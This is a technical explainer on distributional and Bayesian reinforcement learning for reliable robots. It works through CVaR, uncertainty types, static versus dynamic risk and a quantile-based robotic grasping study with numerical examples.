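# Distributional and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Robots

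## Returns, uncertainty and what reliability means for a robot

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers have used the method to make four-legged robots walk over rough ground, to race drones and to assemble parts with robot arms. They usually judge the trained machine by its average score, which can be high even if one attempt in twenty breaks the robot.

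Two families of methods capture information that the average leaves out. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the possible scores that may follow an action and their probabilities. Bayesian reinforcement learning keeps a probability distribution over what the designers do not yet know, such as how slippery the floor is, and updates it as data come in. Either approach can change how a robot behaves, but only counting failures in trials on the physical robot can show whether it fails less often.

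At each time step the robot is in a state (the positions and speeds of its joints, the objects around it) and takes an action, for instance a set of target joint angles. It then receives a reward, a number set by a rule that the designers fixed in advance, such as a bonus for each metre forward and a penalty for a fall. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish), with each later reward discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay. Many systems also train a critic, a second network that predicts returns. Training shifts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts higher returns, so the policy has little chance of learning to avoid anything the critic fails to represent.

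### Training in a simulator

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and the errors cost money, so much of the training happens in a simulator, where thousands of copies of the robot can train at once. But a simulator only approximates the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists what simulators tend to get wrong: links that bend but are modelled as rigid, friction that changes with speed, motors that lag behind their commands, and batteries whose voltage sags under load, so that a joint delivers less torque than the policy commanded. A policy can even score well by exploiting a modelling error, but this stops working on the real robot.

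The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in the simulator and on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it as the absolute difference between the expected return in simulation and the expected return in reality. Because this measure compares only averages, it can miss rare failures. Suppose a policy earns a return of 7.5 on every simulated run. On the robot, it earns 10 in 95% of runs and −40 in the other 5%, when the robot tips over. Both averages are 7.5, so the measured gap is zero.

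The standard remedy for the gap between simulation and reality is domain randomisation, which trains a policy over many simulated variations of physics and sensing. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as making the training distribution broad enough to include the real world. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. Engineers still have to choose the ranges, and if the real floor's friction lies outside them, the policy will not have trained on a floor like it.

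### From an average to a distribution

A wheeled robot can reach a shelf in two ways. Policy A cuts across a ramp, where the robot tips over with probability 0.05. The return is −40 if it tips over and +10 otherwise. Policy B goes round the ramp and always returns 6. The mean return for A is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, so an agent that maximises the mean return will pick A.

A critic could learn such averages by waiting for each episode to end and noting the total. Usually it takes a shortcut, the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one moment to the value of the next:

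Q(s, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′, A′)]

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. R is the immediate reward, S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and E is an average over random outcomes. The expected return equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected return from the next step. Training reduces the difference between the critic's prediction at one step and the reward received plus the critic's discounted prediction at the next step.

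Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the averages out:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′)

Z is the return, a random quantity whose mean is Q. The small D means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though their values may differ on any given run. The critic therefore has to predict the whole return distribution, which it builds from the randomness in the reward, the next state and the return from that state onward.

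Suppose the robot is one step before the ramp, that step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 0.9. The ordinary equation gives a value of −1 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 5.75. The distributional equation gives a return of 8 with probability 0.95 and −37 with probability 0.05. This distribution also has a mean of 5.75, but it keeps the crash as a separate outcome. The ordinary critic stores only the mean, which is not a return that any actual run produces.

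Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the distributional equation converges on the true return distribution. Their guarantee is weaker when the policy keeps improving during training. The mean still converges quickly, but the rest of the distribution, which a cautious robot relies on, may not converge.

A computer also cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so the critic needs a way to represent Z. The 2017 algorithm uses 51 fixed, evenly spaced returns and learns a probability for each. Its designers set the range from −10 to +10 for Atari video games. Applied unchanged to policy A, that range would record the −40 crash as −10 and make the mean look like 9. An alternative is to fix the probabilities and learn the returns. A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of outcomes falls, and the critic can learn the quantiles at a fixed set of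 levels by quantile regression. Too few levels can miss a rare outcome. With five levels at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, every quantile of policy A is +10 and the critic misses the crash, but twenty evenly spaced levels would catch it.

The most flexible choice is a learned quantile function, which Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their network takes any quantile level as an extra input and outputs the return at that level, so the levels don't have to be fixed on a grid in advance. The training data must still include enough crashes for the network to place them correctly in the return distribution.

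### Acting on the bad tail

A return distribution does nothing for safety until something uses it. The 2017 agent still chose its actions by the mean. To act otherwise, one needs a risk measure, a function that turns a return distribution into one number to be maximised. The one that matters most for robots is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α it is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

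CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

where F⁻¹(τ) is the quantile at level τ. Setting α = 1 gives back the ordinary mean.

For policy A at level 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes contains all the crashes (5 per cent) and an equal share of good runs, so CVaR is (0.05 × (−40) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −15. For policy B it is 6, which reverses the ranking. B has the higher CVaR at every level below 0.625, so in this case even mild caution is enough to favour it. The 10 per cent quantile alone would not reveal A's crashes, because that quantile is +10. CVaR does reflect them, because it includes how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are.

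Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give a more principled case for measures of this kind. They set out six properties that any sensible assessment of a robot's risk should have. For example, a robot that incurs a lower cost in every possible outcome must not be rated as riskier. CVaR has all six properties. (They define it for costs, so the bad outcomes are in the upper tail.) The mean and the worst case also have all six, so the properties narrow the choice of measure but don't determine how cautious a particular robot should be.

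A policy trained on such a measure is risk-averse if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, risk-neutral if it uses the plain mean, and risk-seeking if it gives extra weight to good outcomes. With a learned quantile function, maximising CVaR at level 0.1 only requires averaging over quantile levels between 0 and 0.1. Dabney and colleagues tried this on six Atari games and evaluated the results by the ordinary average score. Risk aversion raised scores considerably in two games, but at level 0.1 it lowered scores somewhat in two others. They were not sure exactly why it helped, but suggested that staying alive longer earns more points in many games.

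Both families of methods are decades old. Bellemare and colleagues trace the distributional equation to work by Jaquette in 1973, Sobel in 1982 and White in 1988; they added a version that could train deep networks and win at benchmarks. In 1998, Dearden and colleagues published a Bayesian form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning Q. A year later they put a prior on the unknown probabilities of moving from state to state. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes this approach and Duff's 2002 extension, which makes the current state of knowledge part of the state.

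### Chance and ignorance

In the two-policy example, we assumed that the 5 per cent was known. Nobody knows this figure for a real robot, which adds a second kind of uncertainty.

In the ramp example, dust and small differences in how the wheels meet the edge vary from run to run. This is aleatoric uncertainty, chance variation that remains however much data the engineers collect. The average grip of the ramp's paint, however, is a fixed number that they have not measured. Their uncertainty about it is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with data. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two call for opposite responses during training. Trying an action with high epistemic uncertainty teaches the robot something, while trying one that is merely noisy may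 teach it little and could be dangerous.

The return distribution Z describes the first kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance. A distributional critic can therefore predict a narrow range of returns even for a situation absent from its training data. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two kinds in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If the robot's dynamics are fixed, averaging over chance gives a single expected return. Uncertainty about the dynamics turns that number into a distribution of expected returns, which captures the epistemic part.

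Bayesian methods compute with this second distribution. The designer starts with a prior, the probabilities they assign to hypotheses before seeing data. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. These updated probabilities are the posterior.

Let p be the unknown probability that policy A tips the robot over. Its expected return is 10 − 50p, which exceeds policy B's 6 only if p is below 0.08. Suppose the prior treats every value of p as equally likely. After 20 runs with one fall, the posterior mean of p is 2/22, about 9 per cent, and A's expected return is about 5.5, so B is the better choice. After 200 runs with ten falls, the observed fall rate is still 5 per cent, but the posterior mean is 11/202, about 5.4 per cent, and A's expected return is about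 7.3, so A is the better choice. The standard deviation of the posterior over A's expected return drops from about 3.0 to 0.8 with the extra runs. More runs do not reduce the standard deviation of individual returns, which is about 11 at a true fall rate of 5 per cent.

The flat prior strongly affects the result in the 20-run case because it starts from an expected fall rate of one half. A designer with good reason to expect few falls would have chosen another prior and might have picked A straight away. The choice of prior matters much less with 200 runs, but robot experiments often have closer to 20.

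When the unknown is a whole function instead of a single probability, many Bayesian methods use a Gaussian process, which predicts the function's value at every input with a mean and a variance. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a collection of random variables, one per input, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel specifies in advance how strongly the outputs at two inputs should correlate. Suppose the unknown function gives walking speed for each stride length, and the prior variance is 1 everywhere. One exact measurement reduces the variance to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 at a stride whose correlation with the measured one is 0.9, but only to 0.99 at a stride with correlation 0.1. Because each measurement also reduces uncertainty at similar inputs, Gaussian processes are very useful when every measurement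 requires a hardware trial, provided the kernel's correlations match the robot's behaviour.

Exact Gaussian-process calculations require a lot of computation for large datasets, and robots with many joints and cameras produce large datasets. The common substitute is an ensemble of separately trained networks, whose disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. If K networks predict values μ₁ to μ_K with average μ, the estimate is the mean of the squared differences (μₖ − μ)². Researchers have linked ensembles to approximate Bayesian inference, but the link is loose. Charpentier and colleagues warn that ensembles are not guaranteed to give a meaningful estimate for extreme inputs, where all the networks may give the same wrong answer. They also found no explicit evidence that the disagreement shrinks properly as data accumulate.

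Bayesian methods for robots also differ in what the posterior describes. It can describe the dynamics, meaning how the robot moves in response to commands. To evaluate a policy, the method then repeatedly samples dynamics from the posterior and computes the policy's expected return under each sample. The posterior can instead describe how well each behaviour in a set performs, based on trials of a few of them, without having to explain why some work better than others. Or it can describe the policy itself, as a distribution over the network's weights from which the method samples a policy. These choices involve different trade-offs. A dynamics model, for instance, can be reused for a new task, but an error in it affects every plan made with it.

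Domain randomisation blurs the distinction between chance and ignorance. A training run may draw a new friction value for every simulated episode, so the critic treats friction as random and its return distribution widens. The actual floor has one friction value, or at least a much narrower range, which the engineers do not know. The critic therefore represents their ignorance as aleatoric spread. This is one reason a risk measure such as CVaR can also offer some protection against model error.

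### What counts as reliable

Reliability, for a robot, means a low and measured rate of failure over repeated trials in stated conditions. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes reliability as continuity of correct service, and gives the example of a robot that stays powered through a whole shift but repeatedly needs a person to rescue its samples. A demonstration video would not show this problem. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, similarly distinguishes capability, which a robot can show once, from reliability, which must hold despite variation and compounding errors in use.

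Measuring a low failure rate takes many trials. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is fairly large. The bound is about 14 per cent after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8 per cent after 50, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5 per cent. Policy A, which crashes in one trial in twenty on average, would complete 20 trials without a crash about 36 per cent of the time.

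When two methods are compared over 20 trials, a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent may be sampling noise, according to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026). The survey also warns that trials which share a set-up or an operator may not be independent, in which case a formula that assumes independence makes the robot look more reliable than the trials justify.

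These bounds also do not cover new conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions differ from those of training, and a robot can be robust without being reliable, or the reverse. A robot that fails once in a thousand runs on the laboratory floor is reliable there but may topple on wet grass. Another that succeeds 70 per cent of the time indoors and 68 per cent outdoors is fairly robust but unreliable.

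Papers on cautious robots often report that risk-averse training changes the robot's behaviour, making it walk more slowly, lift its feet higher, or keep further from the wall. These changes show that the training had an effect, and they may well reduce falls. But a slower robot also spends longer on difficult ground, which gives it more time to fall, and without a count of failures we cannot tell which effect is larger.

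A robot that declines the task is an awkward case. A third policy in the example could stay put and always return 0. Its CVaR at level 0.1 would be 0, against −15 for policy A, so a risk-averse robot would do nothing if B were not available. Majumdar and Pavone make the same point about a car whose only goal is never to crash, which "would never leave the garage". A refusal is not a success, because the shelf remains unvisited and somebody else has to do the work. But it also differs from a fall, because the robot is intact and a person can take over after some delay.

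The way we count refusals can determine which policy looks more reliable. Suppose that in 100 trials a standard policy succeeds 90 times and falls 10 times, while a cautious one succeeds 60 times, refuses 40 times and never falls. The cautious policy looks much better if we count only falls, but much worse if we count only completed tasks. If we exclude refusals from the total, its success rate is 100%.

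*SPECOLA* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating robots against explicit requirements, shows that a single pass-or-fail label can leave out a lot even when the robot attempts the task. In one failed run of a bowl-stacking task, the robot stacked the bowls correctly but its arms did not return to their starting position. In another, the arms returned but the bowls had tipped over. A hardware report needs at least that much detail about refusals, including how many there were, in what conditions they occurred and, where it is practical to find out, how many of the refused attempts would have succeeded.

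## Why guarding against bad returns can guard against a wrong model

A policy's CVaR equals its expected return under the worst model within a certain distance of the training model. This is why training on CVaR in a simulator can help on a robot that behaves differently, even though CVaR describes chance within a single model.

To state it, multiply the probability of each outcome in the training model by some factor ξ. Then

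CVaR at level α = the minimum over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The condition E[ξ] = 1 keeps the altered probabilities summing to one. The cap of 1/α means that at level α = 0.1, no outcome can become more than ten times as likely. Raising the worst fraction α of outcomes to the cap and removing all probability from the rest gives the lowest possible mean. This mean is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is the CVaR.

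In the ramp example, policy A tips over with probability 0.05. At level 0.1, reweighting can raise this to 0.5, leaving 0.5 for the good runs. The mean is then 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 10 = −15, the same figure as before. Policy B returns 6 under any reweighting. The identity also connects two thresholds. B has the higher CVaR at levels below 0.625, and the higher mean if A's true probability of tipping over is above 0.08. These thresholds correspond because the cap at level 0.625 is 1.6, and 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08.

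So if the real robot's probabilities stay within the cap, its expected return is at least the CVaR computed in the simulator. This bounds the mean return and limits the failure rate only indirectly. Majumdar and Pavone point out that any measure with the first four of their six properties is, like CVaR, a worst-case mean over some set of distributions, and the choice of measure determines the set.

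### Spreading the error over an episode

A robot takes many steps in an episode, and a modelling error can change the odds at each of them. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, worked out what the identity means in this case. Multiply the probability of the transition at step t by a factor δₜ, keep the probabilities at each step summing to one, and require that along every possible trajectory

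δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

The lowest expected return under these conditions is the CVaR of the whole episode's return. The product of the factors along a trajectory is limited, so the worst case cannot happen at every step. At level 0.1, the limit is 10, so a trajectory can contain one transition that becomes ten times as likely, two that each become about 3.2 times as likely, or ten that each become about 1.26 times as likely.

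The protection therefore depends on how the robot fails. If a single slip ends the episode, CVaR can cover a tenfold rise in the chance of a slip at every step, because no trajectory contains more than one. If a failure takes ten small slips, CVaR covers a much smaller rise in the chance of each. A floor that is more slippery than the simulated one makes every slip more likely, so the same level of CVaR gives less protection to a robot that fails gradually.

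The proof assumes a finite set of states, a finite episode and a fixed policy. It also assumes that each trajectory keeps its return and only the probabilities change. Chow and colleagues planned routes for a simulated vehicle on a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half. In 400 runs on the altered maps, the risk-neutral policy failed over 120 times and a policy trained at level 0.11 failed 5 times. The cautious policy's successful runs had a cost about 4 per cent higher. Moving an obstacle changes which trajectories end in a collision, which breaks the last assumption, so the identity doesn't directly explain the result. A likelier explanation is that the cautious policy's longer routes left room for the vehicle's random sideways moves, and this room also helped when the obstacles had moved.

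### Failures the simulator cannot produce

The reweighting only affects events with nonzero probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Multiplying a probability of zero by ten leaves it at zero. If the simulated wheels never lose contact with the ramp, policy A always returns 10. Its CVaR is then 10 at every level, and even the most cautious agent will prefer it to B.

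A probability that is too low causes a milder form of the same problem. If A tips over in one simulated run in 1,000, level 0.1 raises this to one in 100. A's mean is then 9.5, still well above B's 6. Only a level below 0.0125 would make B the better choice, and the critic would then have to estimate the average of roughly the worst 1 per cent of returns.

In a fully deterministic simulator, a deterministic policy has only one possible return from each starting state. CVaR then equals the mean at every level, and risk-averse training changes nothing. Domain randomisation is one way to make the returns vary. Suppose it draws the floor's friction coefficient uniformly between 0.4 and 1.0, and the return depends only on friction and drops as the floor gets more slippery. CVaR at level 0.1 is then the average return for coefficients between 0.4 and 0.46. Maximising it favours policies that do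 well at the slippery end of the range, which may well help on a floor at 0.3 too, although we can't tell from the return distribution whether it does.

### Caution over the episode and caution at each step

So far we have applied CVaR to the return of the whole episode, which theorists call static risk. With dynamic risk, we apply CVaR at each step, working backward. We start at the last step and replace the uncertain outcome with its CVaR. Then we add the reward from the step before, take the CVaR of the sum, and repeat until we reach the first step.

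*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that static and dynamic CVaR can lead to different policies. In one of its examples, with numbers filled in here, a robot can either stay put for a certain reward of 0.05 or attempt a delivery worth 1, which fails only if the robot slips twice in a row, each time with probability 0.3. The delivery fails with probability 0.09, so at level 0.2 the worst fifth of outcomes has an average of (0.2 − 0.09)/0.2 = 0.55, and the delivery is better under static CVaR. Under dynamic CVaR, staying put is better because the delivery is worth 0. After one slip, the worst fifth of outcomes are all failures, so the value there is 0, and the worst fifth of outcomes from the start all lead to that slip.

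At level 0.2, CVaR can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 5. Static CVaR applies this limit once, which raises the failure probability from 0.09 to 0.45. Dynamic CVaR applies it at both steps, which makes each slip certain. This is why researchers often describe dynamic risk as too conservative.

Dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose a robot has two chances to fall, each with probability 0.1, and receives a reward of 1 only if it avoids both falls. The total probability of falling is 0.19, so static CVaR at level 0.2 is 0.05. Dynamic CVaR raises the probability of a fall to 0.5 at each step, which leaves a 0.25 chance of success and a value of 0.25. For a walking robot that can fall at any moment, dynamic CVaR may therefore be less cautious than static CVaR.

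Dynamic risk remains popular because it is consistent over time. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a plan judged by CVaR at level 2/3 is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every situation that could follow one step later. Dynamic risk rules this out, and they recommend it for sequential decisions, though they concede that its value is harder to interpret. Dynamic risk also lets the policy depend on the current state alone. The best policy for static CVaR may also depend on how much reward the robot has already collected, since a robot that has done well so far can take a bigger gamble.

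### Methods that optimise neither

Many distributional agents, including the one by Dabney and colleagues, use a simpler rule. In each state, they take the action whose predicted return distribution has the highest CVaR. Lim and Malik proved that this rule can miss both the static and the dynamic optimum.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses only after a first slip, when it can try again or accept 0.05. A second attempt fails with probability 0.3, so its CVaR at level 0.2 is 0 and the rule accepts the 0.05. Over the whole episode, accepting has a static CVaR of 0.05, while trying again has one of 0.55. The rule chooses wrongly because it counts the bad luck twice. Only 30 per cent of episodes have a first slip, so the worst 20 per cent of all episodes are the worst two-thirds of those with a slip. The right level after the slip is therefore 2/3, and at that level trying again has a CVaR of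 0.55.

An obvious repair is to update the risk level as the episode unfolds. Chow and colleagues built an algorithm that does this and claimed that it finds the best policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refutes the claim with a one-step counterexample. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one it always receives 10. In the other it can take 0 for certain, or gamble on −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At level 0.5, taking the 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and gambling gives −14, so the best achievable value is 0. The algorithm computes 4 because it lets the action depend on how the reweighting divides probability between the two starting states, whereas a real agent has to commit to one action first.

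The error does not affect the identity, which holds for any fixed policy, and Chow and colleagues' failure counts remain valid as simulation results. Godbout and Durand later proved that in some problems, with this way of tracking risk, no single policy can be optimal for every initial level of caution. They advise training a separate policy for each level.

Methods that track accumulated reward avoid the problem. They rely on another formula for the same quantity:

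CVaR at level α = the maximum over s of { s − (1/α) E[max(s − Z, 0)] }

Here s is a target return, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For the delivery robot, s = 1 gives 1 − 0.09/0.2 = 0.55. The policy takes the current state and the remaining target as input, and is trained to keep the expected shortfall small. This is difficult because the standard version gives feedback only at the end of the episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads the feedback over every step and proves that repeated updates converge on the correct values. Its algorithms approximate the remaining target on a grid, and one run covers all risk levels because each level starts from its own target.

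Muni and colleagues list Bodnar and colleagues' work on robotic grasping and Schneider and colleagues' work on legged robots among the methods affected by Lim and Malik's result. They write that such methods learn a policy that is optimal for neither kind of risk, but the counterexamples prove only that this can happen. How much this hurts performance in practice is also uncertain. On the Atari game Asterix, Lim and Malik found that the simple rule did worse than risk-neutral training on both the mean and CVaR at level 0.25, but they trained only three times per method and warned that longer training could change the outcome. Even if the training rule was flawed, engineers can still estimate the CVaR of a trained robot's return over whole simulated episodes and apply the identity to that figure, although a better policy may exist.

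### An early test on simulated walkers

In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) made an early claim that CVaR training helps a policy cope with the gap between simulation and reality. Their critic represents the return distribution with 51 samples, and the policy learns to raise the CVaR of those samples.

They tested it on three standard simulated tasks, BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in which a machine must walk or run as fast as it can. To imitate imperfect motors, they added random noise to the action forces during evaluation, at four strengths including zero. They trained with five random seeds and ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. On BipedalWalker, every risk-averse policy beat the risk-neutral one at every noise strength. Level 0.9, a very mild caution, did best on HalfCheetah, and level 0.5 did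 best on Walker2d.

In all three tasks, however, a risk-averse policy was already ahead without noise, so CVaR training may simply have produced better walkers. Robustness would mean that the risk-averse policies lose less of their noise-free score as the noise grows, but Singh and colleagues report their results as curves, without figures for that loss. They also do not count falls or test on a physical robot. The identity offers limited support here too, because it covers the added noise only if training already gave similar outcomes some probability.

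### Widening the set of models

The training model and the level α completely determine the set of models that CVaR protects against, so the designer doesn't choose that set directly. Epistemic approaches start by specifying the candidate models explicitly. In a robust Markov decision process, which Chow and colleagues contrast with their own method, the designer specifies a range of plausible dynamics and optimises for the worst of them. That range can include a ramp that tips the robot over even if the standard simulator has no such ramp. A Bayesian method instead weights the candidate models by a posterior over the dynamics.

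The difference is clearest when no failure has occurred yet. Suppose policy A completes 20 runs without a fall. The return distribution estimated from those runs puts all its probability on a return of 10, so its CVaR is 10 at every level. But with the flat prior used earlier, the posterior mean of the fall probability is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, and there is a 17 per cent chance that the true probability is above 0.08, the point beyond which B is the better choice.

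Unlike a fixed α, a posterior also changes as data accumulate. In the earlier example, where the observed fall rate was 5 per cent, the posterior's 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate drops from about 21 per cent after 20 runs to about 8 per cent after 200. CVaR at level 0.1 guards against rates of up to 50 per cent after either number of runs.

But epistemic methods have a similar limitation. Bayes' rule also multiplies probabilities, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the robot does. If the wheels stay on the ramp in every candidate model, the posterior also assigns zero probability to a fall.

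## Grasping with seven robot arms

In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) trained nine policies to pick objects out of a bin, all on the same recorded data. They used risk measures to make some of the policies risk-averse and one risk-seeking, then tested each of the nine on 210 physical grasps. They knew of no earlier use of risk measures on a real robot. The paper appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2020.

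### Choosing an action by sampling

They started from QT-Opt, a system that Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had used to teach seven robot arms to grasp unfamiliar objects. At each step the policy receives a camera image. It then moves or rotates the gripper, opens or closes it, or ends the episode, which lasts at most 20 steps. The reward is 1 if the gripper holds an object at the end and 0 if not, with a small penalty for each step before that.

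QT-Opt has a critic but no separate network for proposing actions, because training the two together is often unstable. The policy therefore has to search for the action that the critic scores highest. This search is difficult because the scores have many peaks, with high scores for movements towards an object and low scores for movements towards the gaps between objects. QT-Opt samples 64 actions, keeps the 6 with the highest scores, fits a Gaussian distribution to those 6, and samples 64 more actions from it. The robot takes the highest-scoring action from this second batch.

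After training on 580,000 recorded grasps, the system succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts on new objects. Training on another 28,000 grasps, collected with the policy as it improved, raised this to 96 per cent.

In Quantile QT-Opt, the critic outputs a list of quantiles instead of one expected return, and a scoring function turns the list into a number. The search over actions stays the same. If a grasp succeeds 70 per cent of the time, then, ignoring any time penalty, the original critic should output 0.7, and a critic with 100 quantiles should output 30 zeros and 70 ones. The mean of those quantiles is also 0.7, but a scoring function that gives more weight to the low quantiles will score the grasp lower.

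### Learning quantiles from single outcomes

No recorded grasp comes with a quantile attached. It has one outcome, and the critic has to infer the quantiles from many of them. Quantile regression does this by penalising predictions that are too high and too low at different rates. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, adapted it for deep reinforcement learning. For a quantile level τ, a prediction θ and an observed return z, the loss is

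τ(z − θ) if the prediction is too low, and (1 − τ)(θ − z) if it is too high

At level 0.1, the loss is 0.05 for a prediction that is 0.5 too low and 0.45 for one that is 0.5 too high. At level 0.9, these losses are swapped. The low quantiles therefore end up near the bottom of the observed returns and the high quantiles near the top.

To see why they settle at exactly the right place, raise the prediction by a tiny amount ε. Let F(θ) be the fraction of returns below θ. For those returns the loss rises by (1 − τ)ε, and for the rest it falls by τε. The average change is

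ε[(1 − τ)F(θ) − τ(1 − F(θ))] = ε[F(θ) − τ]

Raising the prediction θ lowers the loss while F(θ) is below τ and increases it once F(θ) is above τ. The loss is therefore lowest when a fraction τ of returns lies below the prediction, which makes the prediction the τ-quantile.

The training targets come from the distributional Bellman equation and are the reward plus the discounted quantiles predicted for the next step. The loss compares every predicted quantile with every target quantile, so 100 of each require 10,000 comparisons per recorded step. One delayed copy of the critic chooses the next action and another evaluates it, which reduces overestimation.

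The loss has a kink at zero error, where its slope jumps. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues suspected that this could hinder neural networks, so they also tried a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss. It replaces the size of the error, |u|, with

u²/2 if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − κ/2) otherwise

and keeps the unequal weights τ and 1 − τ. Many methods set the threshold κ to 1 and ignore its effect, according to *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024). Bodnar and colleagues used 0.002. The difference matters here because grasping returns lie roughly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1 would put almost every error in the squared region. An unequally weighted squared loss does not find quantiles. For the grasp that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, its minimum at level 0.1 is about 0.21, while the true quantile is 0.

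Bodnar and colleagues built two versions. Q2R-Opt learns 100 quantiles at fixed levels of 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, the midpoints of 100 equal slices of probability. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that the quantile at the midpoint is the best single value to represent a slice. Q2F-Opt uses the learned quantile function described earlier and trains it on 32 random levels at a time. Feeding it lower or higher levels changes how much risk the robot takes. Reweighting the fixed quantiles of Q2R-Opt could do the same, but Bodnar and colleagues left that for later work.

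### Distortion risk measures

All the risk settings in the experiment are distortion risk measures, which average the quantiles with unequal weights. Let g(τ) be the share of the total weight that goes to the worst fraction τ of outcomes. The ordinary mean has g(τ) = τ. CVaR at level α has g(τ) = min(τ/α, 1), so at level 0.4 the best 60 per cent of outcomes get no weight at all. The Wang measure, which comes from the pricing of insurance, is gentler:

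g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + b)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With b = 0.75, the worst half of outcomes gets 77 per cent of the weight. The grasp with a 70 per cent success rate scores 0.7 under the mean, 0.41 under this Wang measure and 0.25 under CVaR at level 0.4.

A learned quantile function can produce the same scores without explicit weights. The method draws levels uniformly between 0 and 1, maps each level τ to a new level β(τ), and averages the quantiles at the new levels. For CVaR, β(τ) = ατ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this operation as sampling levels from a non-uniform distribution.

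The function β is the inverse of g, so in the Wang example g turns 0.23 into 0.5 and β turns 0.5 back into 0.23. Inverting the Wang formula changes the sign of b, which causes confusion between papers. Bodnar and colleagues follow Dabney and colleagues in applying the formula to sampled levels, so their risk-averse setting is −0.75. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) uses the same convention. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) instead applies the formula to the cumulative weights, so positive values are risk-averse. Under Bodnar and colleagues' formulas, risk-averse policies require a convex β, although they write that β should be concave, which is true of g.

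They tested three other measures. The first is a power formula, which at their setting scores an action by the expected worst result of three independent attempts. For the example grasp, this is 0.7³ = 0.34. "Norm" averages three random levels to get each new one, which reduces the weight on both very good and very bad outcomes. "CPW" uses a formula from a psychological theory of how people weigh probabilities. The formula overweights extreme outcomes in that theory, but underweights them when applied to sampled levels.

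### The case for these measures in robotics

The argument that Majumdar and Pavone make for distortion measures starts with a fictional Robot Certification Agency, which asks a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. Their first property, described earlier, is that a robot with lower costs in every outcome never needs a larger deposit. The other five are:

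- A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.
- If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Only the probabilities of the costs matter, not which events cause them.

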